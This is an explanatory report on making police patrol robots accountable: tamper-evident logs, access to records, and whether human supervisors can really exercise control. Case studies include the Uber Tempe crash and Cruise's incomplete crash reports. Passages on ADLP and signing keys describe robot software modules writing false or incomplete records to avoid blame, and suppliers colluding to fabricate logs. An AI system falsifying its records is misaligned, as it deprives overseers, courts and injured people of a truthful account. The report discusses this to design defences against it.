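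Reading information from a model doesn't show that the model acts on it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), simple readout programs could recover the link between words and objects from the internal values over 99 per cent of the time. The fault was later in the model, in the part that produces movement. Likewise, engineers might find that version 7 had recognised the ramp correctly and still not know why the robot turned.

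A better test is to change the internal values and see how the robot's actions change. In activation patching, engineers run the model on two inputs, such as the original images and a copy with the ramp painted out, then transfer some of the internal values from one run to the other. If the robot now walks straight on, those values were part of the cause. Because this takes many runs, researchers often use a faster estimate called attribution patching. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two methods on two current models. The estimate closely matched the full test for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5, especially in its early layers. In GR00T, directional language had large estimated effects on actions while barely changing the internal values overall, so an investigator looking for the biggest internal change could miss this influence.

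*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) is the work closest to the patrol robot's wrong turn. It measures how strongly images, instructions and memory each influence a navigation model's actions. These are still research methods, and a police force should not rely on them to settle a case. But it can easily make such analysis possible later by saving the model file, the policy's memory and the exact inputs, from which engineers can recompute the internal values.

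### A complete log that settles nothing

The cyclist's lawyer may care less about why the robot turned than about whether a person could have stopped it. A log could contain every image, proposal and motor command, and show that a supervisor had logged in and pressed nothing, without establishing whether anyone could have stopped the robot.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) explains that a record can answer a yes-or-no question only if some procedure can derive the right answer from its contents. The robot entered the cyclist's path three seconds after it began to veer. If a supervisor needs 1.5 seconds to react and the robot needs 0.9 to stop, the supervisor could have prevented this with 0.6 seconds to spare. But that assumes the right video was on the screen, the radio link was working normally and the station would have accepted the command. If the link was a second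 slower than usual, the supervisor could not have stopped the robot in time. Unless the log includes the link delay, the records are identical in both cases, and no analysis of them can establish whether the supervisor could have prevented what happened.

Janssen concludes that a record must assign events to the relevant legal category and include the relation on which the legal answer depends. For human intervention, it must show that a person had the authority to override and enough time to do so at the moment of the decision. An open session at the control station does not by itself count as oversight under Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires competence, training and authority. The log therefore has to link the login to a named officer whose training was valid that day and who had the power to press stop without asking anyone.

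The same applies to orders. The log may show that the robot was carrying out order 118 when the cyclist fell. But if the sergeant had withdrawn that order at 14:31:50 and the station had kept sending waypoints, the robot had no valid order. An investigator can find this out only if the log also records withdrawals and when they took effect.

Janssen's argument is about software agents in general. He claims that the two features are necessary but not sufficient, since a record can contain both and still be false or incomplete. The argument covers only questions about particular events, which excludes whether the robot treats two districts equally. He has planned an experiment in which three expert panels try to answer the same questions, one using a plain log, one using a log with the relations added, and one using a log with both relations and legal categories, but he has not reported results.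 He also concedes that the argument may be trivial if existing records already include these features.

For a police robot, even a trivial point would be worth a line in the contract, because these facts take so little storage. If the control station records 100 bytes a second about who has control, what is on the screen and the link delay, a shift adds up to 2.9 MB, about one twenty-thousandth the size of the video.

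## Protecting the record and deciding who may read it

The maker and the police force hold the records of the car-park accident, and those records may embarrass them. The maker may have to compensate the cyclist if version 7 of the policy steered the robot into the ramp, and the police force may have to if the supervisor could have stopped the robot in time. The cyclist's lawyer therefore needs assurance that nobody has changed the log since the accident, and a way to obtain all of it.

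### How records go missing or go wrong

A fall or a flat battery can destroy the last few records, because a computer usually holds new data in memory before writing them to permanent storage. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) examines what it means when software confirms a record, and whether the record can still be recovered after a failure. On the patrol robot, an order that loosens a limit should take effect only once its record is in permanent storage. A stop order should take effect immediately and be logged afterwards, because the robot would keep walking while the record was being saved.

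Clocks drift, so the robot's log and the control station's log may differ on whether the sergeant withdrew an order before or after the robot turned. Somebody with an administrator's password can edit or delete entries weeks later. Even if the log is accurate, whoever holds it can release only the part that starts at 14:32:14, when the checking layer stopped the robot, and leave out the previous four seconds, when the robot was veering.

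### A chain of hashes

The fingerprints that identify software versions, called hashes, can also protect records. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. Comparing file sizes is a poor substitute. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, cite a company that monitored public web addresses and found 298 pages whose hash had changed, 294 of which were still the same size.

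In a hash chain, each hash covers the new record and the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

H is the hash function, and h(0) is a random starting number. In a toy version, h(0) is 5, and H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the record and keeps the last two digits.

| | Original record | Hash | Altered record | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 47 | 12 | 47 |
| 2 | 30 | 59 | **31** | 60 |
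| 3 | 45 | 58 | 45 | 65 |
| 4 | 20 | 26 | 20 | 75 |

Changing record 2 changes its hash and every later one, so if an editor leaves the stored hashes alone, anyone who recomputes them will find a mismatch. The toy function is weak because lowering record 3 from 45 to 38 would bring its hash back to 58 and hide the change. With SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find a record that compensates in this way.

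But an editor who controls the whole log can recalculate the later hashes, and the altered chain ending in 75 is then as consistent as the original. Deleting records 3 and 4 is even easier, because the chain then ends in 59 and every remaining link is correct. To detect either change, somebody outside the editor's control must already know that the fourth hash was 26.

The patrol robot can therefore send its latest hash and serial number to an outside body every 60 seconds. Once the hash for 14:33:00 has arrived, nobody can change anything recorded before then without detection. Only records made since the last transmission can still be rewritten undetected, and these cover at most a minute while the radio link works. The raw hashes for an eight-hour shift total about 15 kilobytes.

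The whole car-park accident could still fit between two hashes sent a minute apart. If the last hash went out at 14:32:00, somebody with access to the robot could have rewritten the record of the veer before the next one was sent. The robot should also send a hash immediately after every stop, blocked proposal or contact with a person, which here would have ended that opportunity at about 14:32:14. A robot can't send hashes from an underpass, so the outside body should note each missing hash, and the force should have to explain it.

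The exchange also helps date records when the robot's clock is wrong. When the outside body receives a hash, it knows that the records already existed. If it replies with a random number and the robot includes this number in its next record, that record can't be older than the reply. Together, the two messages show roughly when a record was made.

### Proving one record without revealing the rest

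To check one record against a hash chain, an outsider needs every later record up to the next hash held outside. That may be acceptable for a minute of motor data, but it's awkward if the other records concern other people. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing each record individually, then hashing the results in pairs and repeating until one hash, the root, remains.

With four records, someone can prove that record 3 belongs to the tree by supplying the record, the hash of record 4 and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. The checker calculates a root from these and compares it with the tree's root. Each doubling of the tree adds only one hash to the proof, so a tree of 2²⁰ records (about a million) needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Many robot records are easy to guess, so anyone with the hash of record 4 could hash "stand still" and see whether it matches. Adding a secret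 random number to each record before hashing prevents this.

According to *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026), Crosby and Wallach showed in 2009 that such trees work efficiently for logs, and the Certificate Transparency framework later used them at internet scale. Only the tree's root has to be kept in a trusted place. For robots, White, Caiazza and colleagues preferred a chain in *Black Block Recorder* (2019). Adding a record to a chain always takes the same amount of work, whereas adding one to a tree takes more as the log grows. The patrol robot can keep a chain while it walks, and the control station can build a tree from each minute's records.

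### Signing keys and false records

A hash shows that a record is unchanged but not who made it, so the robot signs each hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The private key should be kept inside a protected chip that signs data but never releases the key, because a technician who copied it could sign a false log on a laptop.

White and colleagues run the recorder in a protected part of the processor, called an enclave, and seal its key there. The robot has a second key, and the outside ledger accepts a hash only if both the recorder and the robot have signed it, so an attacker who has compromised only one of them can't add a forged hash. The chain can also resume from the last known hash after a brief power failure, which is useful for a battery-powered robot.

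None of this helps if the record was false when the robot first wrote it. If somebody tapes over a camera, or changes the recorder's code to write "waypoint left" when the planner ordered "waypoint straight ahead", the chain will preserve the false record. For altered code, Ghanem and Al-Bander propose attestation, in which the hardware certifies which program produced a record. They acknowledge that this proves which code ran, not that the code behaved correctly. Attestation also depends on the hardware being sound, and it doesn't protect against a covered camera.

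Yoon and Shao (2019), in *ADLP*, look at false records written by a robot's own programs. The programs may come from different suppliers, each with a reason to avoid blame. If a traffic-sign program fails to recognise a stop sign, it could record that it received a picture without one. A program can also hide or invent a message, attribute a message to another program, or record the wrong time for it.

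To prevent this, the sender and receiver exchange signed hashes of every message, and each logs the other's signature. In the patrol robot, the policy would sign each proposal and the checking layer would sign a receipt for it. The policy's supplier could then no longer claim that the policy had proposed something else. But the method fails when both sides collude, and if the same company made the policy and the checking layer, it could fabricate both sides of an exchange. An investigator's best check is then to compare the logs with evidence that the company doesn't control, such as footage from the car park's own camera.

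A record can also be genuine but incomplete. In the web-monitoring case, the company's software stopped reading 74 addresses at 8,388,608 bytes, its own limit. The hashes were correct but covered only what the software had read. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to state whether the observation was completed, what it was drawn from and what was left out. The robot's record could include a note that camera 3 was off from 14:20 to 14:35.

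### What protection costs the robot

The calculations take little computing power. In *Accountability of Things* (2023), a design for smart devices, the device computes two hashes per entry, sends hashes to an outside "log notary" and needs extra storage only for the current hash of its chain. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) reduces each control step to a 40-byte record and reports that getting from sensor to ledger takes less than 0.3 milliseconds on a small processor. At ten policy decisions a second, the delay adds up to less than 3 milliseconds per second. Processing the 500 motor readings a second individually would be more demanding, so the robot should hash them in batches. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026), which is about software agents, uses batches in this way and puts the overhead at about 0.67 bytes per record.

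Two robot recorders send their hashes to a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, with each block containing the hash of the previous one. White and colleagues calculated the traffic for a small wheeled robot that records about 1,000 messages, or 1.4 megabytes, a second. Sending one hash per second for each of its 20 data streams takes about 110 kilobits a second, roughly 1 per cent of the recorded data, while sending every hash takes about 400 kilobits a second. Their recorder lost about as many messages as the standard one until the workload used the full capacity of a single processor thread.

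Fernández-Becerra, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024) reported less encouraging results in *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents*. They simulated a robot driving through a hospital and varied how often the recorder stored a hash.

- With one hash for every 100 messages, the recorder lost less than 5 per cent of messages compared with an unprotected one.
- With one for every 50, it lost less than 10 per cent.
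- With one for every 10, losses could exceed 30 per cent in data streams of about 100 messages a second or more.

Protecting the rest of the record does not justify losing a third of the motor data. The difference between the two studies may partly come from which steps have to wait for others. White and colleagues add every message to the chain but send only some of the hashes, and they point out that this still reveals any change, though less precisely. If Fernández-Becerra and colleagues' recorder hashes only every hundredth message, as parts of their description suggest, somebody could alter the other 99 unnoticed. Their tests also ran on a server with a simulated blockchain, so we can learn little from them about performance on a small onboard computer or about the delays and fees of a public network.

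A police force probably doesn't need a blockchain. The main advantage of a blockchain is that no single organisation can rewrite the ledger, but White and colleagues warn that trust can weaken if there are too few participants or one of them dominates. They add that a blockchain preserves the order of events but doesn't guarantee their exact time. Sending a signed hash of the record to both a court registry and an inspectorate would provide much of the same protection, and an official could easily explain it to a judge.

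### A gap in the AI Act

The law does not clearly require any of these measures. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that Article 12 of the AI Act requires logs but does not require them to be tamper-evident. Their reading fits the wording. Article 15 does require resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, but a police administrator who edits the log with a valid password would be hard to describe as one. The British government's risk-management toolkit for public-sector AI, published in September 2026, also calls for logging and for preserving material for legal review, but not for tamper evidence.

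An independent auditor does not make up for this. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, even an auditor appointed by a regulator detects none of the cases in which an operator has rewritten an ordinary log, but detects all of them when the log is tamper-evident. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from measurements, but the logic is hard to dispute because a carefully rewritten log contains nothing for the auditor to find. The force's contract should therefore require the hash chain, the outside copy and the 60-second interval.

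### Who holds the record

| Holder | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | has the tools and engineers to read the log | may be liable for the accident; may want the video for training |
| Police force | needs the log for complaints and discipline; already answers for its data | its own officers gave the orders |
| Independent body | has the least to gain from hiding anything | costs money; becomes another store of sensitive video; may lack the skills to read it |

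White and colleagues leave the log with its custodian, normally the robot or its maker, and send only the hashes outside. This is good for privacy, since the outside parties don't see anyone's face. However, the hashes can only be used to detect a false copy of the log, not to force anyone to hand over the true one.

A crash involving a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how much this matters. Another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Its cameras recorded this, but according to the suspension order that California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued on 24 October, the video Cruise presented to the department ended at the first stop. The department wrote that it learned of the second movement from another government agency.

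Cruise maintained that it had shown regulators the full video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm it hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to do so, but internet problems had probably kept some regulators from seeing all of it. The firm also found that staff had not mentioned the dragging. The evidence about Cruise's written reports is clearer. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under a consent order with the federal road safety agency over incomplete crash reports. In November, the US Justice Department announced that the company had admitted submitting a false report that left out the dragging, and would pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

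The company already had the evidence, so better sensors or a more detailed log would have made no difference here. A copy sent automatically outside the company's control would have helped most. A hash of the complete recording, deposited with the regulator on the day, could have exposed a shortened file if someone had checked the file against it, but it would not have corrected the written report.

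The patrol robot's contract can require the robot to send an encrypted copy of its records to the force's outside oversight body after any contact, fall or emergency stop. The copy covers everything from one minute before the event until the robot next sits down. The start and end are fixed in advance so that nobody can choose them after seeing the video. Under the contract, the force keeps the full log, and the maker receives extracts when it needs them for an investigation or for approved retraining.

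The AI Act also gives regulators some access. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) explains that Article 21(2) obliges a provider to give a competent authority access to the automatic logs on a reasoned request. But this covers only logs under the provider's control, so a maker that has delivered the robot and keeps no logs has nothing to hand over. An injured cyclist also cannot use the article to get the logs, because it gives access to competent authorities. The contract should therefore also name the people who can demand a copy and set a deadline for supplying it.

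### The people in the recordings

A police robot's log also records everyone who walks past the robot. If ten people pass it every minute, its cameras capture 4,800 appearances in a shift and 144,000 in the 30 days for which the force keeps video. Some of those people are on their way to a clinic, a mosque or a lawyer's office. More complete evidence about the robot reveals more about them, so sending a full copy to three organisations would be a poor way to protect the record.

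The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs need not stop the force from deleting video after 30 days, since data-protection law can override it, as Kainan and Hershman point out. The force can delete a video without breaking the log's hash chain if the chain contains only the video's hash. If the video itself were a record in the chain, removing it would break the link to the next record. *Agent-Native Telemetry* stores bulky data separately and keeps its hash, size, location and retention class in the main record. Nobody can reconstruct a deleted video from its 32-byte hash, but anyone can use the hash to test whether a copy that turns up later is genuine. The force should also log each deletion with a name and a reason, so that it stands out if someone deletes the video of one embarrassing afternoon and calls it routine.

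Sealed storage limits who can watch the video. The robot encrypts each minute with a different key, and opening a minute takes approval from both the force's data protection officer and the oversight body. An investigator with permission for 14:31 to 14:33 can't watch the rest of the day's video. Destroying a key also makes every copy of that minute unreadable, including forgotten backups. Losing a key by accident has the same effect, so the officer and the oversight body need a tested procedure for keeping spares.

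The log also records what was on supervisors' screens and how quickly they reacted. This information is necessary after an accident, but a manager could also use it to rank staff by reaction time. Supervisors who expect this may start pressing stop early to protect their scores, which would spoil the data as evidence and as training material. The force should restrict these fields to investigations and safety tests.

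Redaction creates another technical problem because blurring a face changes the video's hash. The force can keep the original sealed and sign the blurred copy together with the original's hash, so that a court can compare the two. *Proof of Authenticity of General IoT Information with Tamper-Evident Sensors and Blockchain* (2025) describes a neater method for structured data, which uses a Merkle tree so that the holder can disclose parts of a record and prove that they belong to the original. The force could use this method to disclose the order and the motor commands from the patrol robot's log while showing a bystander's position only as a hash.

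Automatic blurring also makes mistakes. Thirty seconds of video from four cameras at ten pictures a second is 1,200 pictures. If the software misses a face in 1 per cent of them, the face is left unblurred in 12 pictures, and one is enough to identify somebody. A person therefore has to check the result. This is slow, and it becomes expensive when requests cover weeks of footage.

### Claims by the public

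Public authorities will receive requests for their robots' records. Chula Vista, a city near San Diego, sends police drones to emergency calls, and in 2021 the newspaper publisher Arturo Castañares asked for a month of their video under California's public-records law. The city refused, arguing that all of the video was exempt as investigative material, and a trial court agreed.

In December 2023, a state appeals court rejected this blanket exemption in *Castañares v. Superior Court* and divided the footage into three groups. The police may withhold video that is part of an investigative file, and also video from an investigation into whether somebody has broken the law, even if no file exists. Video from a purely factual inquiry, such as a drone sent to look at a water leak or a stranded motorist, is not exempt on these grounds. The court sent the case back to the trial court to sort the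 footage and, where necessary, weigh the public interest against the burden of reviewing and blurring it, but did not order the release of any particular video. In 2024, the California Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

The ruling is fair to both sides, but it is harder to apply to a patrol robot than to a drone. A drone flies to a specific call, so the police can usually say why it was there. The patrol robot records for eight hours, and most of its video shows people unconnected to any call or investigation. Under the court's reasoning, a police force would struggle to claim that every minute is investigative. Yet releasing all the video would let an abusive former partner search it for somebody's daily route.

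The force can handle later claims much more easily if it labels recordings as it makes them. Every patrol order already has a number and a stated reason, so the control station can mark each minute as routine patrol, response to a call or part of an investigation. A clerk could then find the relevant minutes without watching a month of video. An officer might label everything "investigation" to keep it secret, so the oversight body should check a random sample.

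Much of what the public needs to know doesn't require video. The Policing Project proposes that police disclose, for each deployment, how the robot served an authorised purpose, what kind of incident it was, what types of data and analysis were involved and how it ended. For patrol robots, police would normally also have to announce the locations in advance and explain why they chose them. An attorney general, inspector general or similar official would carry out routine audits. Police could not reuse data collected for an authorised purpose for an unauthorised one. From a published list of patrols, a resident could notice that the robot was outside the same meeting hall on six Fridays. The oversight body could then open the sealed video for those evenings and check whether the officers had been recording who went in.

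## Whether a supervisor can exercise command in practice

In the car-park accident, a trained supervisor was logged in and had the authority to press stop, but did not press it. A stop button only helps someone who notices the problem, understands it and acts in time, so the accident alone doesn't show that the supervisor was in command and failed. Experiments and at least one fatal accident suggest that people often can't do this, and that their ability to do it depends heavily on how many machines they watch and what information the machines provide.

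### Automation bias

People who work with automated systems tend to rely on them too much and to discount information that contradicts them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this automation bias leads users to overlook problems that the system fails to flag and to act on its wrong advice. The patrol robot's supervisor could miss a blocked doorway because no alert sounded, or approve a crossing into traffic because the robot proposed it.

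The same report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A control station therefore encourages approval if a supervisor can approve a crossing with one tap but has to open a menu and type a reason to refuse it.

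The bias is not always large. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task with AI advice. Participants switched from their own answer to wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of cases in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. A supervisor with this habit would refuse some safe crossings, which mostly causes delay.

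Participants' motivation also matters. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers with no stake in the task, while the four that did not find it all tested experts on realistic work. A trained police supervisor may therefore resist bad advice better than the average participant. However, these experiments mostly gave people a recommendation to judge, whereas a supervisor spends much of the shift waiting for a problem that may not come.

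### Losing track of the robots

To supervise a robot, a person has to know what it is doing, understand what that means and anticipate what will happen next. Psychologists call this situational awareness. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured it in six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed, who supervised simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots wore a headset showing a three-dimensional model of the site. Three times in each seven-minute session, the experimenter paused the simulation, hid the display and asked questions, such as how many drones had stopped, why, and how many would probably stop within the next minute.

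| Drones per pilot | Awareness of drone status (maximum 1) | Workload (scale of 1 to 10) | Inspection points covered per drone | Points covered by the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 4.2 | 39.6 | 198 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 5.8 | 38.2 | 382 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 6.3 | 32.1 | 482 |

The fleet covered more ground with each added drone, but the pilots knew much less about what the drones were doing. With 15 drones, pilots mostly gave up on detailed control and reacted to alerts, and one said it was easier to "just let it go". Most of the professionals thought five drones was a realistic number for actual flights. A police force that judged its staffing by the distance its robots patrol would see the added coverage but not how much less its pilots knew.

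Six pilots are too few to establish a precise limit, and their scores varied widely. GPS failures also became more frequent in larger fleets, which gave the pilots more to track besides the extra drones. But inspecting buildings in a simulator is probably easier than supervising robots among pedestrians.

A supervisor who has lost track of a robot needs time to catch up before taking over. In a 2017 driving-simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to resume control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with typical times of about 4.5 seconds for those who had only been watching the car drive and 6 seconds for those who had been reading. These times run only until the driver took control, and good control may take longer. A supervisor switching from another robot's video also has to work out where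 the new robot is, whereas a driver can look up and see the road.

In the car-park case, the supervisor had another robot on the screen. The patrol robot entered the cyclist's path after three seconds, so a supervisor who needed 4.5 seconds to get oriented could not have prevented it.

### Staffing the patrol robots

Suppose that each of the four patrol robots works independently for ten minutes and then needs the supervisor for one. Each one needs help for one minute in eleven, so together they take up 4/11 of the supervisor's time, or 36 per cent. This looks like a comfortable workload. But when one robot calls, the chance that at least one of the other three also needs help is

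1 − (10/11)³ ≈ 25 per cent

The four robots make about 175 calls in an eight-hour shift, so around 43 of them overlap with another robot's problem.

The formula assumes that the robots need help independently of one another, which is often untrue on a street. When a football match ends, all four may meet the same crowd. If each robot can then work for only three minutes between calls, each needs help a quarter of the time. Together they take up all the supervisor's time, and the chance of an overlap rises to 58 per cent, even if their calls are otherwise unrelated. A faulty update could also make all four call at once.

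The formula also leaves out waiting, which means a robot in the queue needs help for longer than a minute. In a standard queueing model where working and helping times vary randomly, a robot that needs help has a 27 per cent chance of having to wait, and the robots that wait do so for 72 seconds on average. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from tests of a single robot that ten robots would occupy an operator for an average of 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task, but notes that these averages do not limit how many alerts can occur at once or how long robots may wait.

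Engineers often estimate how many robots one person can handle with a formula called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below a set threshold. Interaction time is how long a person needs to restore that performance. Dividing neglect time by interaction time and adding one gives the most robots one person could supervise, which for the patrol robot is 10/1 + 1 = 11. A supervisor with 11 robots would be busy every minute of the shift, and could keep up only if no two robots needed attention at the same time.

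Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, explain why the real number is lower. They cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. This alone would reduce the patrol supervisor's maximum from 11 robots to 7. They also add the time that robots spend waiting, either in a queue or because nobody has noticed that they need help:

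fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each patrol robot waits an average of one minute, the estimate falls from 11 robots to 6. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, in which one operator supervised four military drones, including waiting times reduced the estimated capacity by up to 67 per cent. The main cause was lost situational awareness. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator dealt only with exceptions, the estimate fell by 36 per cent. The same reductions would cut the estimate of 11 patrol robots to fewer than 4 and about 7 respectively, though a street patrol may differ a lot from an air mission. Cummings and Mitchell describe even the corrected formula as an upper limit rather than a prediction.

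Other research gives higher numbers. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator could command 8 to 12 robots, and notes that an operator can command more by giving a single command to a whole group. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes early tests with simulated robots in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, though the experimenters thought this figure depended heavily on the task.

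These figures are a poor basis for police staffing because they measure how many robots a person can keep working usefully. A patrol robot can follow its route perfectly while forcing people off the pavement, and unless the performance threshold covers this, the formula counts it as successful neglect time. Fan-out also doesn't measure how likely the supervisor is to see a sudden hazard. Suppose the supervisor watches one video at a time and divides any free time equally among the four robots. While one robot walks by itself, there is a 75 per cent chance that none of the other three needs help, and the supervisor spends a quarter of that free time watching it. The robot is on the screen for only about 19 per cent of the time it walks by itself, so roughly four in five sudden hazards would begin unseen.

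### The Uber crash in Tempe

One person watching one machine can fail too. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under software control killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's log in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

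| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and unknown object, alternating | stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | travelling along the next lane |
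| 1.5 | unknown object | partly in the car's lane; planned to steer round |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | bicycle | sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The sensors had detected the woman in good time. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It also was not designed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's training prepared its operators for them. No sensor or system reported a fault during the trip.

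When the software finally recognised the danger, it waited a second before acting, because Uber wanted to avoid hard braking after false alarms. The design relied on the operator to intervene during that second but did not alert her when it began. By the end of that second, the software could no longer prevent a collision with the braking it was allowed to use, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 kilometres an hour.

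The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down, including five of the last six seconds. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The board therefore named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

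It also listed Uber's failings as contributing causes. The company had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and cut the impact speed to below 16 kilometres an hour in the other three.

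The operator's distraction was deliberate, but the NTSB also considers it a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it usually works. The board cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. This operator had completed the route 73 times under software control. Improving the patrol robot's policy could therefore make its supervisor worse at catching the remaining failures.

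Investigators could use the log to follow the software's classifications to a tenth of a second, but the log did not protect the woman on the road. A system can keep a full audit trail even when human command fails completely.

### Oversight as an excuse

In a 2022 article, the legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies assign to them. He argues that requiring oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable, so a government can adopt it without fixing the flaws. The requirement also shifts responsibility from the agencies and companies that chose the system to the official who uses it.

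In a 2019 study by Green and Yiling Chen, participants judged pretrial case files with and without a computer-generated risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities in those decisions.

People are probably much better at noticing that a robot is about to hit a child than at predicting a defendant's behaviour, so Green's evidence does not show that a patrol supervisor is useless. His remedy is still a good one for robots. An authority would first have to show that the system suits its purpose, then produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. California's AB 481 already requires public review for some police equipment, but not evidence that oversight works.

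An experiment with drones illustrates how oversight can become a formality. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people monitored videos of a delivery drone that got into ten critical situations. Participants had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system left some participants all six options and restricted others to four, two or one by greying out unsafe actions. It always left the correct action available until the last situation, in which every action led to a crash.

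People with only one option made more accurate decisions but felt less responsible for a crash, less knowledgeable and less able to affect the outcome. Reducing six options to four or two changed neither accuracy nor how responsible people felt. Participants rejected every option in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Restricting the options therefore improved safety only when it left no meaningful choice, and Faas and colleagues ask whether requiring a human still makes sense then. They measured how responsible people felt rather than how responsible they were, and the participants were not professional supervisors. Even so, an authority should not expect much independent judgment from a supervisor who has an "approve" button and seven seconds to decide.

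If something goes wrong, that supervisor may still take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, the nearest person can absorb the blame even if they had little control, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

The aftermath in Tempe partly fits this description. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The operator was the only person to face criminal charges, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She bore some of the blame because she had broken a clear rule against using a phone, but others had decided to remove the second operator, disable Volvo's braking and hold back the alert.

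### Meaningful human control

Neither Green nor Elish shows that human control is impossible. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out in 2018 what it would take, and their account does not depend on anyone holding a stop button. A system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions:

- **Tracking:** its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
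- **Tracing:** its actions can be traced to at least one person in its design or use who understands what it can do, and who also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

The Tempe car failed the tracking condition. Everyone involved had a reason to avoid hitting pedestrians wherever they crossed, but the software could not respond to that reason away from a crosswalk. The crash can be traced to the engineers and managers who knew that the software would hold back its braking and relied on the operator to intervene. It may also be traceable to the operator, depending on how well she understood this limitation.

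On this account, people can control the patrol robot even when nobody is watching it. If the force wants doorways kept clear and the robot reliably moves aside, the robot's behaviour tracks the force's reasons. A supervisor who doesn't understand the robot's behaviour has little control over it, even with a perfect stop button. The account therefore supports setting limits in advance.

However, the conditions are difficult to apply. The commander may want a robot to stay close to a crowd, the supervisor may want it to keep its distance, and the people in the crowd may want it to leave, so someone has to decide whose reasons count. Tracing is also easy to fake, because a manager can sign a statement that they understand the robot when they don't. An authority would have to test the manager's understanding, for example by asking them to predict what the robot will do when a camera fails.

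Green's critique and this account can be reconciled, because both reject the idea that a person's presence is enough. They differ in emphasis, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe control that good design could achieve, while Green doubts that governments will design for it if a nominal overseer already satisfies the law.

### Giving the supervisor a real chance

The most direct remedy is to give each supervisor fewer robots. Reducing the number from four to two lowers the chance that a call comes while another robot needs help from 25 to 9 per cent, but the force needs twice as many supervisors. A cheaper option is for two supervisors to share eight robots. A call then has to wait only if at least two of the other seven robots need help, which has a chance of about 13 per cent under the same assumptions. But supervisors will more often have to help a robot whose patrol they have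 not been following.

Supervisors also need breaks from monitoring. After the Tempe crash, Uber limited its operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift and returned to two operators per car. The patrol force could rotate its supervisors between the control station and other duties halfway through an eight-hour shift.

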